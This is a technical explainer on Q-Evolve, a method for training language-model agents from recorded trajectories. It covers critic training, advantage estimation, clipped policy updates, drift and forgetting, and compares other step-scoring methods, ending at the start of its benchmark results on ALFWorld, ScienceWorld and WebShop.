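The last step of a successful attempt therefore counts three times as much as the first step of a failed one. The target for a last step contains the real outcome, so it is more reliable than a target made of predictions. When the critic learns to score the last steps accurately, the steps before them get better targets too. The extra weight on successes helps when the agent is weak and most of its attempts fail.

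The weights also make the critic more optimistic. In the four-action example, if the situation comes near the start of an attempt, the success has a weight of 1 and each failure 0.5, which raises the 0.9 expectile from 0.75 to 0.86. The weights also apply to Q, so they can bring back some of the confusion between skill and luck. If the same final action succeeds by chance in one attempt out of four, its weighted average is 0.33 instead of 0.25.

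For both reasons, the critic's forecasts are not success rates. This may matter little for training, because step rewards depend on how the forecast changes from one step to the next. In the same example, the weighted expectile would be 0.86 near the start, 0.83 halfway and 0.82 at the end, so most of the added optimism would cancel out.

The formula has a different weakness in WebShop. A purchase with a reward of 0.1 and a perfect purchase both have d = 1, so they get equal weight. Their rewards still differ, but the weighting doesn't direct the critic towards the better purchase.

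### From forecasts to step rewards

With the critic trained, the simplest score for a step is the change in V from before the step to after it, plus any reward received:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

This relies heavily on two neighbouring forecasts, and either could be wrong. Q-Evolve instead uses generalised advantage estimation, which adds part of what happened later:

A_t = δ_t + γλA_{t+1}.

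The calculation starts at the last step, where A equals δ, and works backwards. A_t is the step's advantage, meaning how much better the step turned out than the critic expected. Q-Evolve uses this advantage as the step reward when it updates the policy. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls the weight given to later events.

For example, suppose a successful attempt has four steps, and the critic's forecasts before them are 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8. The final reward is 1, with no discounting (γ = 1).

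| Step | Forecast before it | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.30 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The forecast fell from 0.6 to 0.3 during the second step, so the step scores −0.3 when λ is 0. When λ is 0.5, the method adds half of the third step's advantage, and the score becomes −0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0. When λ is 0.9, the score is −0.3 + 0.9 × 0.68, or about 0.31. Raising λ can therefore turn a discouraged action into an encouraged one, even though the record and the critic stay the same.

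The right score depends on why the forecast fell. The agent may have made a mistake, such as putting the cloth back in a drawer, and then corrected it at the third step. In that case −0.3 is a fair score, and 0.31 rewards the mistake because the agent recovered from it. But the critic's forecast for the third situation may have been too low, when it should have been 0.6 or more. If so, the second step did no harm, and a score of −0.3 would punish the agent for the critic's error.

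A low λ therefore makes the scores more vulnerable to errors in individual forecasts, while a high λ gives each step credit or blame for later actions and luck. This is a trade-off between bias, from systematic errors in the critic, and variance, from noise in the rest of the attempt. At λ = 1, the score is the final reward minus the forecast before the step, so later forecasts have no effect. λ also determines how quickly the weight on later changes in the forecast falls with distance. With no discount, a change ten steps later counts at 35% of its size when λ is 0.9, but only 0.1% when λ is 0.5.

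According to the third-party summary, Zhang and colleagues chose this method over the single-step difference Q − V because bootstrapping noise corrupts single-step scores too much on long tasks. Like the rest of the critic, the method doesn't require returning to an earlier point in the game or using human labels.

The expectile also affects the sign of the scores. Suppose each of the four actions in the example ends the attempt. A critic that used the mean would score the three failures at −0.25 and the success at 0.75, which averages to zero. With the 0.9 expectile, the failures score −0.75 and the success only 0.25. An action has to be better than most of those in the pool to get a positive score, so much of the critic's information is about which actions to avoid, and the policy update has to be able to use that information.

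### Why the penalties stay out of the step rewards

Q-Evolve uses penalties, such as −0.2 for an invalid command, to help train the critic, but leaves them out of the advantages. The r_t in the formula for δ_t contains only the environment's reward.

Including the penalties for invalid commands in the total could change the agent's objective. An ALFWorld attempt that succeeds after six invalid commands would score 1 − 6 × 0.2 = −0.2, while an attempt that fails using only valid commands would score 0. Training on these totals would favour the failed attempt.

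The critic's forecasts do not cause this problem, even though the penalties influence them. In the four-step example, the single-step scores of 0.1, −0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 add up to 0.5, which is the final reward (1) minus the first forecast (0.5). The other forecasts cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. The forecasts therefore cannot change which complete attempt from the same starting point has the highest total, however the penalties affect them.

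This is an example of potential-based reward shaping. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) uses the general form

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ assigns a number to each situation. Adding rewards in this form leaves the best policy unchanged, provided that Φ is zero once the task is over. The single-step score δ is the same expression with V as Φ. A raw penalty of −0.2 for an invalid command does not have this form, so nothing later cancels it.

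The penalties can still reach the policy indirectly. If malformed outputs tend to precede more failed commands, the critic will learn a lower forecast for the situations after them, and the step that led there will get a lower score. The cancellation is also complete only when λ is 1. When λ is lower, nearby forecasts count for more than distant ones, and a distorted forecast can affect the score of an individual step. According to the third-party summary, keeping the penalties in the critic's training but out of the advantages worked better than including them in both or dropping them.

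### Other ways to score a step

Developers can get step scores from several other sources. Each requires something different, and each becomes unreliable under different conditions.

| Source of the scores | What it needs | Where the scores become unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Critic trained on recorded actions (Q-Evolve) | A pool with both successes and failures | Situations and actions unlike those in the pool |
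| Search tree (QLASS) | Many attempts, branching from shared early steps | New actions that the scoring model rates at test time |
| Repeated continuations | The ability to restart from any step | When continuations are few or luck matters |
| Process reward model | Labels for individual steps | Tasks unlike the labelled ones |
| Language model as judge | A judge that understands the task | Steps that the judge misunderstands |
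| Implicit step rewards | Better and worse attempts to compare | Steps that accompany success without causing it |
| Progress advantage | The model before and after reinforcement learning | Tasks that the earlier training did not prepare it for |

### Search trees and repeated continuations

Like Q-Evolve, QLASS starts by training an agent to imitate experts. The agent then attempts each task many times, and Lin and colleagues arrange the attempts in a tree whose root is the task. Attempts that begin with the same steps share a branch until they diverge. To limit computation, the agent tries alternatives only during roughly the first three to five steps, and it stops expanding a branch that has ended with no reward.

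Lin and colleagues then work backwards from the final rewards with a Bellman backup. Each step's label is its own reward plus the discounted value of the best step explored after it. This maximum covers only actions the agent actually tried, so the labels avoid the overestimation that comes from guessing the values of untried actions. A second model, the QNet, learns to predict the labels. At test time, the agent samples several actions at each step and takes the one the QNet rates highest.

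In one ALFWorld example, the agent has to cool a lettuce and put it on a countertop. The imitation-trained agent completes these steps but then keeps opening and closing the fridge until it runs out of time. At the decisive step, the QNet assigns a very high value to cooling the lettuce and only 0.10 to closing the fridge.

Building the tree takes many environment steps. On ALFWorld, Zhang and colleagues report 600,000 for QLASS, against about 20,000 for Q-Evolve. The tree search also uses the best result among the explored branches instead of averaging over possible outcomes, so in an environment with random results, one lucky continuation can make an ordinary action look good.

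A related approach averages the results of several continuations from each step instead of taking the best. For a 30-step attempt, eight continuations from every step would take about 3,500 environment steps if each continuation ended at step 30. Even then, when the chance of success is 50%, the average of eight continuations has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, which would hide most differences between neighbouring steps. *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* uses a more selective search, Monte Carlo tree search, to estimate step values, and then trains a second model on preferences derived from those values.

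Lin and colleagues compared three kinds of label on the same trees by using each to guide the agent as it produced new training data. Labels based on the best explored branch gave the best results. Averaging the final rewards did slightly better than copying the attempt's final reward to every step.

### Rating new actions at test time

QLASS creates its labels only from actions the agent has tried, but the QNet then has to rate whatever the agent proposes in a new task, including untried actions. QLASS still scored 70.3 on WebShop with about 240,000 generated tokens. A method that made several complete attempts and kept the best scored 68.4 with 400,000 tokens, even though it used the true rewards to choose.

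Zhang and colleagues got the opposite result when they used their own critic only to choose among new actions at test time, without updating the policy. According to the third-party summary, the agent did worse than one trained by imitation alone because the critic had not been trained on the proposed actions and situations it had to score.

*Planning without Search* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2025) trains a critic with a modified form of implicit Q-learning and uses it to advise a large language model whose weights stay fixed. For each plan the model proposes, the critic estimates the probability of several good and bad outcomes, and the model can then revise the plan. In tests on web shopping, a social deduction game and persuasion, this method did better than both training the agent itself with reinforcement learning and searching at test time.

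The three results suggest that a critic can be useful beyond its training data, though how far seems to depend on what it rates and what it learned from. The QNet could compare actions directly because it learned from trees in which the agent had tried several in the same situation. Hong and colleagues' critic rates broad plans instead of exact wording, and a new plan may resemble recorded ones more closely than a new command does. None of these experiments tests either explanation separately. Q-Evolve avoids rating untried actions during training, since its critic scores only the recorded steps that the policy then learns from.

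### Process reward models and judges

A process reward model learns from labels on individual steps and can then score new steps. Researchers have developed such models mostly for mathematics, where the steps are lines of reasoning. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* explains that they are harder to build for agents because human labels for long attempts cost too much, and because an attempt can't be continued repeatedly from the same point when a step sends an email or deletes a file.

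Models trained for one kind of task may not transfer to another. In the same paper, two agents, Gemma4-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, made eight attempts at each task in four agent benchmarks, and different scoring methods then each picked one attempt. ThinkPRM-7B, a model trained to check multi-step reasoning, picked attempts with average success rates of 30.9% for Gemma and 52.2% for Qwen, compared with 33.1% and 54.7% for random picks. A 14-billion-parameter version did about as well as chance.

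A general language model can judge actions without being trained on step labels. *ProCeedRL* (2026) gives the judge the task, the history and the latest ALFWorld action, and asks for a score from 0 to 10, an analysis and a suggested alternative. The agent can then use this feedback to improve its action. The judge can assess an action that is missing from the trajectory pool, which a critic trained on that pool cannot do reliably. But the score depends on the judge's understanding of the environment, and the final reward doesn't automatically correct it.

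*From History to State* uses a language model once, before training begins. GPT-5.5 drafts rules for rewarding steps, based on a description of the task, and the developers implement them as a fixed program. This takes little compute and gives the same result every time. However, the rules go directly into the agent's reward, so a badly chosen rule can steer the agent away from the real task, just as the penalties that Q-Evolve excludes can.

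### Scores from a model's own probabilities

A method from September 2025 learns implicit step rewards alongside the agent. It uses pairs of attempts in which one ended better than the other, and trains a second language model so that it favours the better attempt. The score of each action depends on how much more likely the second model is to take it than a reference policy is:

step score = β log [π_scorer(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)],

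where β sets the scale. If the scorer gives an action a probability of 40% and the reference gives it 20%, the score is 0.69β. If the scorer's probability is only 10%, the score is −0.69β. Training pushes the sum of these scores to be higher for the better attempt.

The method needs no step labels, and a judge can supply the comparisons when the task has no checkable reward. But each comparison covers a whole attempt. If the agent happened to look in a drawer more often in successful attempts, looking in drawers can get a positive score even though it contributed nothing. More comparisons will reduce the effect of such coincidences, but they cannot show which of two actions helped if the two always occur together.

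*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* gets scores from the same kind of ratio without training a second model. Many companies publish one version of a model from before reinforcement learning and another from after it. The paper calls the log ratio of their probabilities the progress advantage. Its derivation starts from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β, for which the best possible policy is

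π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp [(Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β].

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

Q(s, a) − V(s) = β log [π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)],

so the ratio equals the advantage. Here Q and V include the cost of the KL penalty as well as the reward. The result also holds when the environment responds randomly, because Q already averages over what might happen next.

In the test with eight attempts per task, selecting attempts by progress advantage gave average success rates of 38.8% and 62.1%, well above chance and ThinkPRM. It helped most on WebShop. On AgentDojo, a test of agents that use software tools, it did worse than always taking the agent's most probable action, with success rates of 43.3% against 48.5% for Gemma4-4B and 91.8% against 94.8% for Qwen3.5-9B.

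The proof assumes that reinforcement learning found the best possible policy, which outsiders can hardly check for a published model. They may also lack the right earlier version. To test the effect, the researchers trained their own small model on Sokoban and scored 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. The method picked a successful attempt every time with the true starting model as the reference, but beat random selection by only 4.1 percentage points with a related base model. In FrozenLake, a game in which each intended move works only 80% of the time, the method fell far short of perfect selection even with the true reference.

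The progress advantage would be hard to use as the main reward in a self-evolving loop. An agent that has only imitated experts has no version trained by reinforcement learning, so the method has nothing to compare the agent with in the first round. In later rounds, an action would score well because earlier updates had made it more likely. Training on that score would strengthen the agent's existing preferences, including mistaken ones, without new evidence from the environment. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* instead uses the progress advantage to choose between attempts, predict failures and find the step where an attempt went wrong.

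## Updating the agent while keeping it close to the data

Once every recorded step has a score, Q-Evolve updates the policy on the same pool of trajectories. The update has to make high-scoring actions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, without moving the policy so far that the scores no longer apply. Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of doing this, and the first hardly improved on plain imitation.

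### Imitating the better actions

*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) treats the update as a form of imitation. It trains the policy to copy recorded actions, but gives more weight to the better ones, by maximising the average of

exp(A/β) · log π_θ(a | s),

where A is the action's advantage and β controls how strongly the advantage affects the weight. With β at 1, an action with an advantage of 0.5 has a weight of 1.65, and one with an advantage of −0.5 has a weight of 0.61.

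*Learning to Fold* (2026) explains that the exponential comes from maximising expected improvement while keeping the agent close, in KL divergence, to the policy that produced the data. The solution multiplies each of that policy's probabilities by exp(A/β) and rescales them to add up to 1. The regression then trains the agent to match the result, using only recorded actions. *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (2021) adds that these actions can come from a mixture of policies from different training iterations, so the method suits a pool like Q-Evolve's.

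Its weakness is that an exponential is always positive, so the policy is still trained to copy even the worst action in the pool. In the earlier example of four recorded actions from one situation, the 0.9 expectile gave each of the three failures an advantage of −0.75 and the success 0.25. With β at 1, each failure has a weight of 0.47 and the success 1.28. A policy fitted to these weights would choose the success 48% of the time, up from 25%, and a failure the rest of the time. Lowering β to 0.2 would raise the success's share to 98%, but training would then depend on a few highly scored steps, including any that the critic overrated.

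No choice of β makes the objective discourage a bad action if the pool contains no other action from the same situation. If the bad action has a weight of 0.61, the objective for that situation is 0.61 · log π, which is highest when the policy takes the action every time. The low weight only slows the policy's approach to that point. Such cases are common in text environments because the histories of different attempts diverge quickly. The model can still learn from better actions in similar situations.

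Sometimes ignoring bad actions is enough. *Learning to Fold* describes a prizewinning entry in a 2026 robotics competition on folding clothes. The method limited advantages to between −2 and 2, then applied the weights by loading good moments from the recordings more often. The best moments were therefore about 55 times as likely to be loaded as the worst, which the robot almost never trained on.

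According to a third-party summary of *Self-evolving LLM Agents with In-distribution Optimization*, Zhang and colleagues first tried advantage-weighted regression in Q-Evolve because implicit Q-learning normally uses it to update the policy. After one round on ALFWorld, it scored 64.3 in familiar rooms and 67.9 in new ones, barely above the 60.0 and 67.2 of imitation alone. The method they adopted instead scored 87.9 and 86.6. The summary attributes the gap to regression's inability to suppress bad actions, but the two methods also limit the size of an update differently, so suppression may not explain all of it.

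### Improving a policy from fixed records

The replacement is a version of behaviour proximal policy optimisation, which Zhuang, Lei and colleagues developed for learning from a fixed set of records in *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023). They first clone the behaviour policy by imitation, then ask when they can safely use the same records to improve the clone.

They start from an identity that compares any two policies. The gain from replacing an old policy with a new one equals the old policy's advantages, added up over the situations that the new policy would visit and the actions it would take there. Calculating this directly would mean running the new policy, which is impossible with a fixed set of records. Zhuang and colleagues therefore substitute the situations in the records. They prove that

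true gain ≥ estimated gain − 4γA_max · D_max · D_avg − 2γA_max · D_max · M.

A_max is the size of the largest advantage, and γ is the discount factor. D_max is the largest distance between the new policy and the clone in any situation, and D_avg is the average distance over the situations that the clone visits. M measures how poorly the clone fits the records. It is the average, over all recorded actions, of one minus the probability that the clone gives to the action.

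The distance is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For example, a change from 50–50 to 90–10 has a distance of 0.4. Both deductions contain D_max, so they shrink towards zero as the new policy approaches the clone. This is a mathematical reason to raise the estimated gain while limiting the change. The averages also add up over the steps of an attempt, so the guarantee weakens on long tasks.

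The largest distance over all possible situations cannot be calculated in practice, so Zhuang and colleagues replace it with an average over sampled situations. The guarantee therefore motivates the algorithm but does not strictly apply to it. The objective has the same form as that of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for agents that practise during training, except that its situations come from the records.

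Zhuang and colleagues tested the method on D4RL, a set of benchmarks made mostly of recordings from simulated robots. Across the locomotion, hand-manipulation and kitchen tasks, their method scored a total of 1,253, compared with 831 for the clone it started from and 970 for implicit Q-learning. Part of its lead over implicit Q-learning came from the clone, which already scored higher on the hand-manipulation tasks (132 against 118). The results show that the update can work with fixed data, but they are weak evidence of how well it suits a language model, because the tasks involve continuous movements instead of text.

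### Q-Evolve's objective, term by term

Q-Evolve maximises the average, over the steps in the pool, of

min[ηA, clip(η, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) · A] − α · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

The first part uses the step rewards to change the policy, and the second penalises distance from a reference policy. Zhuang and colleagues' objective has only the first part, with equal limits on both sides.

The probability ratio η is the new policy's probability for the recorded action divided by the old policy's. If the old policy took the action 20% of the time and the new one takes it 22%, η is 1.1. According to the third-party summary, the old policy is the earlier version of the agent that generated the data. But an expert wrote the actions in the demonstrations, so for those steps η measures how far the agent has moved from its own earlier behaviour, not how far it is from the expert.

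Raising η increases the objective when the advantage A is positive, and lowering η increases it when A is negative. Advantage-weighted regression has no equivalent of the negative case.

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the limits with the nearest limit. Suppose ε_low is 0.3 and ε_high is 0.1, values chosen here for illustration. The old policy gives one action a probability of 0.20:

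| New probability | Ratio | Objective if A = 0.5 | Objective if A = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.35 |
| 0.14 | 0.7 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.22 | 1.1 | 0.55 | −0.55 |
| 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.55 | −0.75 |

Raising the probability of a well-scored action above 0.22 does not increase the objective, nor does lowering the probability of a badly scored one below 0.14. Because the objective takes the smaller of the two expressions, clipping only removes the incentive for further movement in the rewarded direction. If the probability of a badly scored action has risen to 0.30, lowering it still increases the objective.

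The limits given on Zhang and colleagues' project page let an update lower a bad action's probability more than it can raise a good one's. Overrating an action is more dangerous than underrating one, because the overrated action appears more often in the next round. But suppressing an action also makes others more likely, and the critic may have scored none of them. If an action's probability falls from 0.20 to 0.14 and the others share the difference in proportion to their own probabilities, each becomes 7.5% more likely. Actions that were almost impossible remain so, but a plausible untested action can gain noticeably.

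The project page adds the KL term to an expression that is otherwise to be maximised. Read literally, this would reward the agent for moving away from the reference. The formula above subtracts the term instead, following the method's stated purpose of staying close to the data. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (Zhou, Meng and colleagues, 2026) writes its own penalty in two consistent ways, subtracting it from an objective to maximise and adding it to a loss to minimise, in which the reward has a minus sign.

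### Scores from a different policy's continuation

Q-Evolve differs from Zhuang and colleagues' method in where it gets A. Q-Evolve averages only over recorded actions, while their objective uses actions drawn from the policy in recorded situations. Their critic may therefore have to score actions that are not in the records, and their method relies on the policy staying near the data to keep those scores usable.

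Zhuang and colleagues also reject generalised advantage estimation for fixed data, because it requires the policy being improved to choose the steps that follow an action. They use the single-step difference Q − V instead. Q-Evolve uses generalised advantage estimation anyway and takes the later steps from the recorded data. In a demonstration, an expert took those steps. If the expert takes a risky shortcut and handles the consequences well, the shortcut gets a high score, even if the agent would usually fail after taking it.

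The agent's own attempts can correct this because they show how it performs after the same kind of shortcut. The third-party summary also reports that Zhang and colleagues' choice outperformed Q − V on ALFWorld.

Q-Evolve scores every step before the policy update begins and keeps those scores until the next round. Experiments by Zhuang and colleagues support this design. As their policy changed, the original behaviour policy's advantages became slightly out of date, but they still worked better than new ones estimated for the changed policy from the same fixed data.

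### Why clipping is not a hard limit

In the example, the objective stops increasing once the action's probability reaches 0.22, but the probability can still go higher. A training step has a fixed size, so it can move the probability from 0.219 to 0.24. The clipped term will not move it back, because the objective is flat above 0.22.

Changing the model's weights also affects many situations at once. If training makes "go to countertop 1" more likely in ten kitchens, it will probably become more likely in an eleventh, regardless of the ratio there. An action that appears in no trajectory has no ratio in Q-Evolve's objective, so clipping cannot limit it directly, though the KL penalty can.

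Limits on single rounds also compound, so ten rounds at the illustrative upper limit can raise the action's probability from 0.20 to

0.20 × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.52.

Ten rounds of decreases could lower the action's probability to about 0.006. According to the third-party summary, training runs for two rounds on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld and three on WebShop. With the illustrative limits, three rounds of increases would raise the probability to only about 0.27.

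Zhuang and colleagues observed this kind of drift in two simulated hopping tasks. Their method repeatedly resets its starting point to the improved policy, so without further restrictions, the ratio between the current policy and the original clone could leave the intended range. The ratio stayed within the range when they multiplied the clipping limit by 0.96 at each of the first 200 training steps. In one of the tasks, training could fail badly if the limit stayed fixed or if it shrank too fast, by a factor of 0.90.

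However, a version that held the policy to its original starting point, by always comparing it with the original clone, improved less than the version with a moving starting point. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that loosening this constraint somewhat helps the agent make full use of the data.

A KL penalty measured from the original policy grows quickly with this kind of drift. If the other actions keep their relative proportions, raising one action's probability from 0.20 to 0.22 gives a KL divergence of about 0.001, and raising it to 0.52 gives about 0.25. The penalty would be roughly 200 times as large after ten rounds as after one. If the reference policy were also updated each round, the divergence would never exceed about 0.005.

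### Small changes to many tokens

A language model's action usually consists of several tokens, the pieces of words that the model writes one at a time. Zhang and colleagues' project page describes the update as amplifying tokens with positive advantages and suppressing harmful ones, which suggests that the clipping applies to each token separately.

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the ratios multiply. A five-token command becomes about 1.6 times as likely if every token has a ratio of 1.1, and falls to about 17% of its original probability if every ratio is 0.7. With a ratio of 1.1 on every token, a 100-token text becomes about 13,800 times as likely.

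A probability cannot exceed 1, so only a text that started below 1 in 13,800 can gain that much. Most individual 100-token passages start far below that. An agent that writes out its reasoning before each command can therefore change its written plans drastically in one round while every token stays within its limit. An agent that writes only short commands can change its output much less.

### Choosing which limit to widen

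Q-Evolve allows more movement downwards than upwards. DAPO, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025 for training models to reason, instead raises the upper limit above the lower one so that the model keeps exploring.

Clipping slows the learning of rare but correct actions because it limits growth in proportion to the current probability. With an upper limit of 0.1, the objective rewards raising an action's probability from 1% to 1.1% in one update, but no further. If every update reached the limit, the action would need 42 updates to pass 50%, compared with 15 for an upper limit of 0.3. *UP* (2026) objects to conservative clipping mainly because it cuts off the update for correct reasoning in which the model has little confidence.

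*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) identifies a further difficulty with hard questions, which is that the model must first find a correct answer by chance. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about an 8% chance of producing at least one correct answer in eight independent attempts, and clipping then limits how much that answer can change the policy. Meanwhile, answers the model already favours appear often, and training repeatedly raises their probability, so the model becomes more confident and its answers less varied.

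One remedy is to suppress wrong answers more strongly. In *EAPO* (2026), which studies open-ended question answering, training only on negative samples scored 0.792 on a measure of answer quality, compared with 0.787 for equal weights and 0.688 for training only on positive samples. The paper links heavy positive weighting to less varied answers and heavy negative weighting to more varied ones. This supports Q-Evolve's preference for strong suppression, although answering a question in one go is much simpler than acting in an environment for dozens of steps.

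Too much suppression can also disrupt training. A weak model produces more failures than successes, so updates that lower probabilities can outweigh those that raise them. *BAPO* (2025), a method for training on data from an earlier or different policy, adjusts both limits during training so that positively scored samples keep a target share of the total update. It widens the upper limit when successes would otherwise have too little influence. Some methods also add a limit for badly scored tokens that have become much more likely. The influence of these tokens would otherwise grow with the ratio, but *UP* describes how this extra limit removes that influence entirely beyond a chosen threshold.

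How wide the upper limit should be depends largely on the source of the scores. A wider limit suits a model that gets fresh, reliable rewards, such as checked answers to maths problems, because the next batch of attempts will soon reveal any overshoot. Q-Evolve works with a fixed pool and a critic's estimates, so an error goes uncorrected until the next round. Promoting good actions slowly also does little harm in Q-Evolve, because imitating the demonstrations has already made many of them likely. Its tight upper limit would be a more serious handicap if the pool lacked demonstrations and the right action were rare.

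### Situations that the limits do not cover

The ratios and penalties described so far concern what the agent does in a given situation. But its actions also determine which situations it reaches, so a small change early in an attempt can lead it to situations that few trajectories cover.

Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, derive the exact correction for training a policy on text written by a different one. The correction for each token has two factors. One is the familiar ratio for the token itself. The other compares how likely the two policies are to reach the situation in which the model writes it. A language model's situation is the text so far, so this second factor is the product of the ratios of all earlier tokens. The full correction at token t is therefore

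R_t = η₁ × η₂ × … × η_t.

The same formula holds for an agent if its situation includes the full history. The environment's replies add probabilities, but these are the same for both policies and cancel out, leaving only the probabilities of the agent's own outputs.

Suppose an updated agent goes straight to the countertop 90% of the time instead of 50%, and then takes the cloth 90% of the time instead of 60%. The correction for the second step is 1.8 × 1.5 = 2.7, because the new agent reaches the countertop 1.8 times as often and, once there, takes the cloth 1.5 times as often. Token-level clipping uses only the 1.5, so training gives too little weight to situations the new agent reaches more often and too much to those it now avoids.

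Cai and colleagues measured both factors during training with GRPO, an algorithm that clips each token's ratio separately. The token ratios stayed fairly stable from the start of a response to its end, but the ratio for the situation drifted further and further from 1. Long responses also coincided with eventual collapse and a growing KL divergence between the policies. GSPO, which clips one average ratio for the whole response, also collapsed.

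Using the exact correction is impractical because a long product is extremely noisy. If the logarithms of the ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance of R_t is about 1.7 after 100 tokens and 22,000 after 1,000. Cai and colleagues instead take the geometric mean,

(η₁ × η₂ × … × η_t)^(1/t),

whose variance shrinks as the text grows. They combine it with limits that narrow along the response, from 0.2 at the first token to 0.0003 below and 0.0004 above at the last. Because the mean conceals a product, even the narrowest limit leaves room for a large change. After 20,000 tokens, an average ratio of 1.0004 means that the whole text has become about 3,000 times as likely.

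In tests, the full method, TAPO, trained steadily. Using the exact product instead made training highly unstable, and removing clipping led to sudden collapse. A constant clipping limit of 0.2 was too loose for later tokens, and GSPO's much narrower limit was too tight for early ones.

The gains over the best alternative were small, however:

| Method | Ratio it clips | Maths average | Coding average |
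|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Each token | 27.7 | 52.4 |
| DAPO | Each token | 34.6 | 54.3 |
| GSPO | Whole response | 35.1 | 53.7 |
| RIPO | Each token | 40.5 | 57.2 |
| TAPO | Everything up to each token | 41.0 | 58.6 |

RIPO corrects only token ratios but came within half a point of TAPO in maths, and beat it on two of the four maths tests. Cai and colleagues' work is therefore stronger evidence that the drift exists than that correcting for it is essential. Their tasks involved maths and code, with no environment responding to the agent. They also removed the KL penalty from every method, so the collapses do not show what would have happened to GRPO with a penalty, although Pu and colleagues' ungated runs collapsed despite having one.

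Q-Evolve's average does not correct for changes in the situations that the agent reaches. The situations that the updated agent reaches enter the pool only when it makes new attempts for the next round. Until then, the old situations stand in for the new ones, as in Zhuang and colleagues' derivation. This is reasonable if the agent changes little in a round, but becomes less so as attempts get longer.

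### Drift in how the model reads its tasks

Training can also change how a model represents text that it never has to write. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on maths problems, which they call queries, using GRPO with a KL penalty on its responses. The divergence over responses stayed nearly flat, but a second divergence, based on the probability the model gives to the wording of the problems, rose steadily.

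Zhou and colleagues used a fixed set of training problems, but the probability the model assigned to each problem's text changed. This shows that a penalty on responses can leave other parts of the model free to change. Unlike Cai and colleagues' situation ratios, it does not show the model reaching unfamiliar situations. An agent's text also includes observations that it reads but doesn't write, so a similar drift could affect how it interprets a room description or a shop page, though Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

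They then replaced the penalty on responses with one on the query probabilities, and gave more weight to problems that the starting model found typical. On six maths tests, averaged over a wide range of randomness settings, accuracy rose from 27.4% to 33.6%. The share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 57.5% to 61.1%, although it fell slightly on one test. They changed the penalty and the weighting together, so the gain does not isolate the effect of controlling query drift. The results do suggest that keeping a model's responses close to their starting point is not always the most useful restriction.

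### Retaining earlier abilities

Staying close to the starting policy may also help a model retain what it could do before training. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's earlier abilities than supervised training did when both reached similar performance on a new task. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the trained and original models, measured on the new task.

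Their explanation is that a model learning from its own samples tends to find a solution near its existing behaviour. Suppose a model solves a task by one method 9% of the time, by another 1% of the time, and fails the other 90%. If it learns only from its own successes, it will use the first method 90% of the time and the second 10%, a KL divergence of 2.3 from the original model. If it instead copies an expert who always uses the second method, the divergence is 4.6. Both versions always succeed, but the second has changed more than the task required.

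Q-Evolve falls between these two cases because it learns from both expert demonstrations and its own attempts. The initial imitation could already cause much of the forgetting, and a penalty measured from the imitation-trained policy would not undo it. Zhou and colleagues' result is another reason for caution, because a divergence measured only on a model's responses can miss other changes in the model. ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld all test the skills that Q-Evolve trains, so measuring forgetting would require separate tests of the agent's earlier abilities.

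## Benchmark results for the full training loop

Zhang and colleagues tested Q-Evolve's full loop on three open models of similar size. Their project page gives results on all three benchmarks for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and on ALFWorld for Qwen2.5-7B.

### The test tasks

Zhang and colleagues list scores for several older methods that are identical to those in earlier papers, so they very probably used the same training and test tasks. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, divided the benchmarks as follows:

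| Benchmark | Expert demonstrations | Average turns in a demonstration | "Seen" test tasks | "Unseen" test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 1,938 | 4.9 | 200 | – |
| ScienceWorld | 1,483 | 14.4 | 194 | 241 |
| ALFWorld | 3,321 | 10.1 | 140 | 134 |

The "seen" tasks are also absent from the training data, but they resemble the training tasks more closely than the "unseen" ones do. In ALFWorld, an unseen task takes place in a new room but belongs to one of the same six types. ScienceWorld's unseen tasks differ more from the training tasks. For example, an agent may train on boiling water and then have to boil lead. Neither benchmark tests whether the agent can handle an entirely new kind of task.

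The tasks are also fairly short, with demonstrations averaging between 5 and 14 turns, although Zhang and colleagues present Q-Evolve as a solution for long tasks with delayed rewards. Song and colleagues removed two ScienceWorld tasks because their solutions were too long, but credit assignment would be hardest on tasks like these.

### Results with Llama-2-7B

The main comparison reports the average reward on a scale from 0 to 100. On ALFWorld, this equals the percentage of games won.

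| Method | ALFWorld seen | ALFWorld unseen | ScienceWorld seen | ScienceWorld unseen | WebShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 17.9 | 5.0 |
| Imitation alone | 60.0 | 67.2 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 63.1 | 62.1 |
| PPO | 22.1 | 29.1 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 64.2 | 45.3 |
| Best of several attempts | 62.1 | 69.4 | 70.2 | 57.6 | 67.9 | 65.4 |
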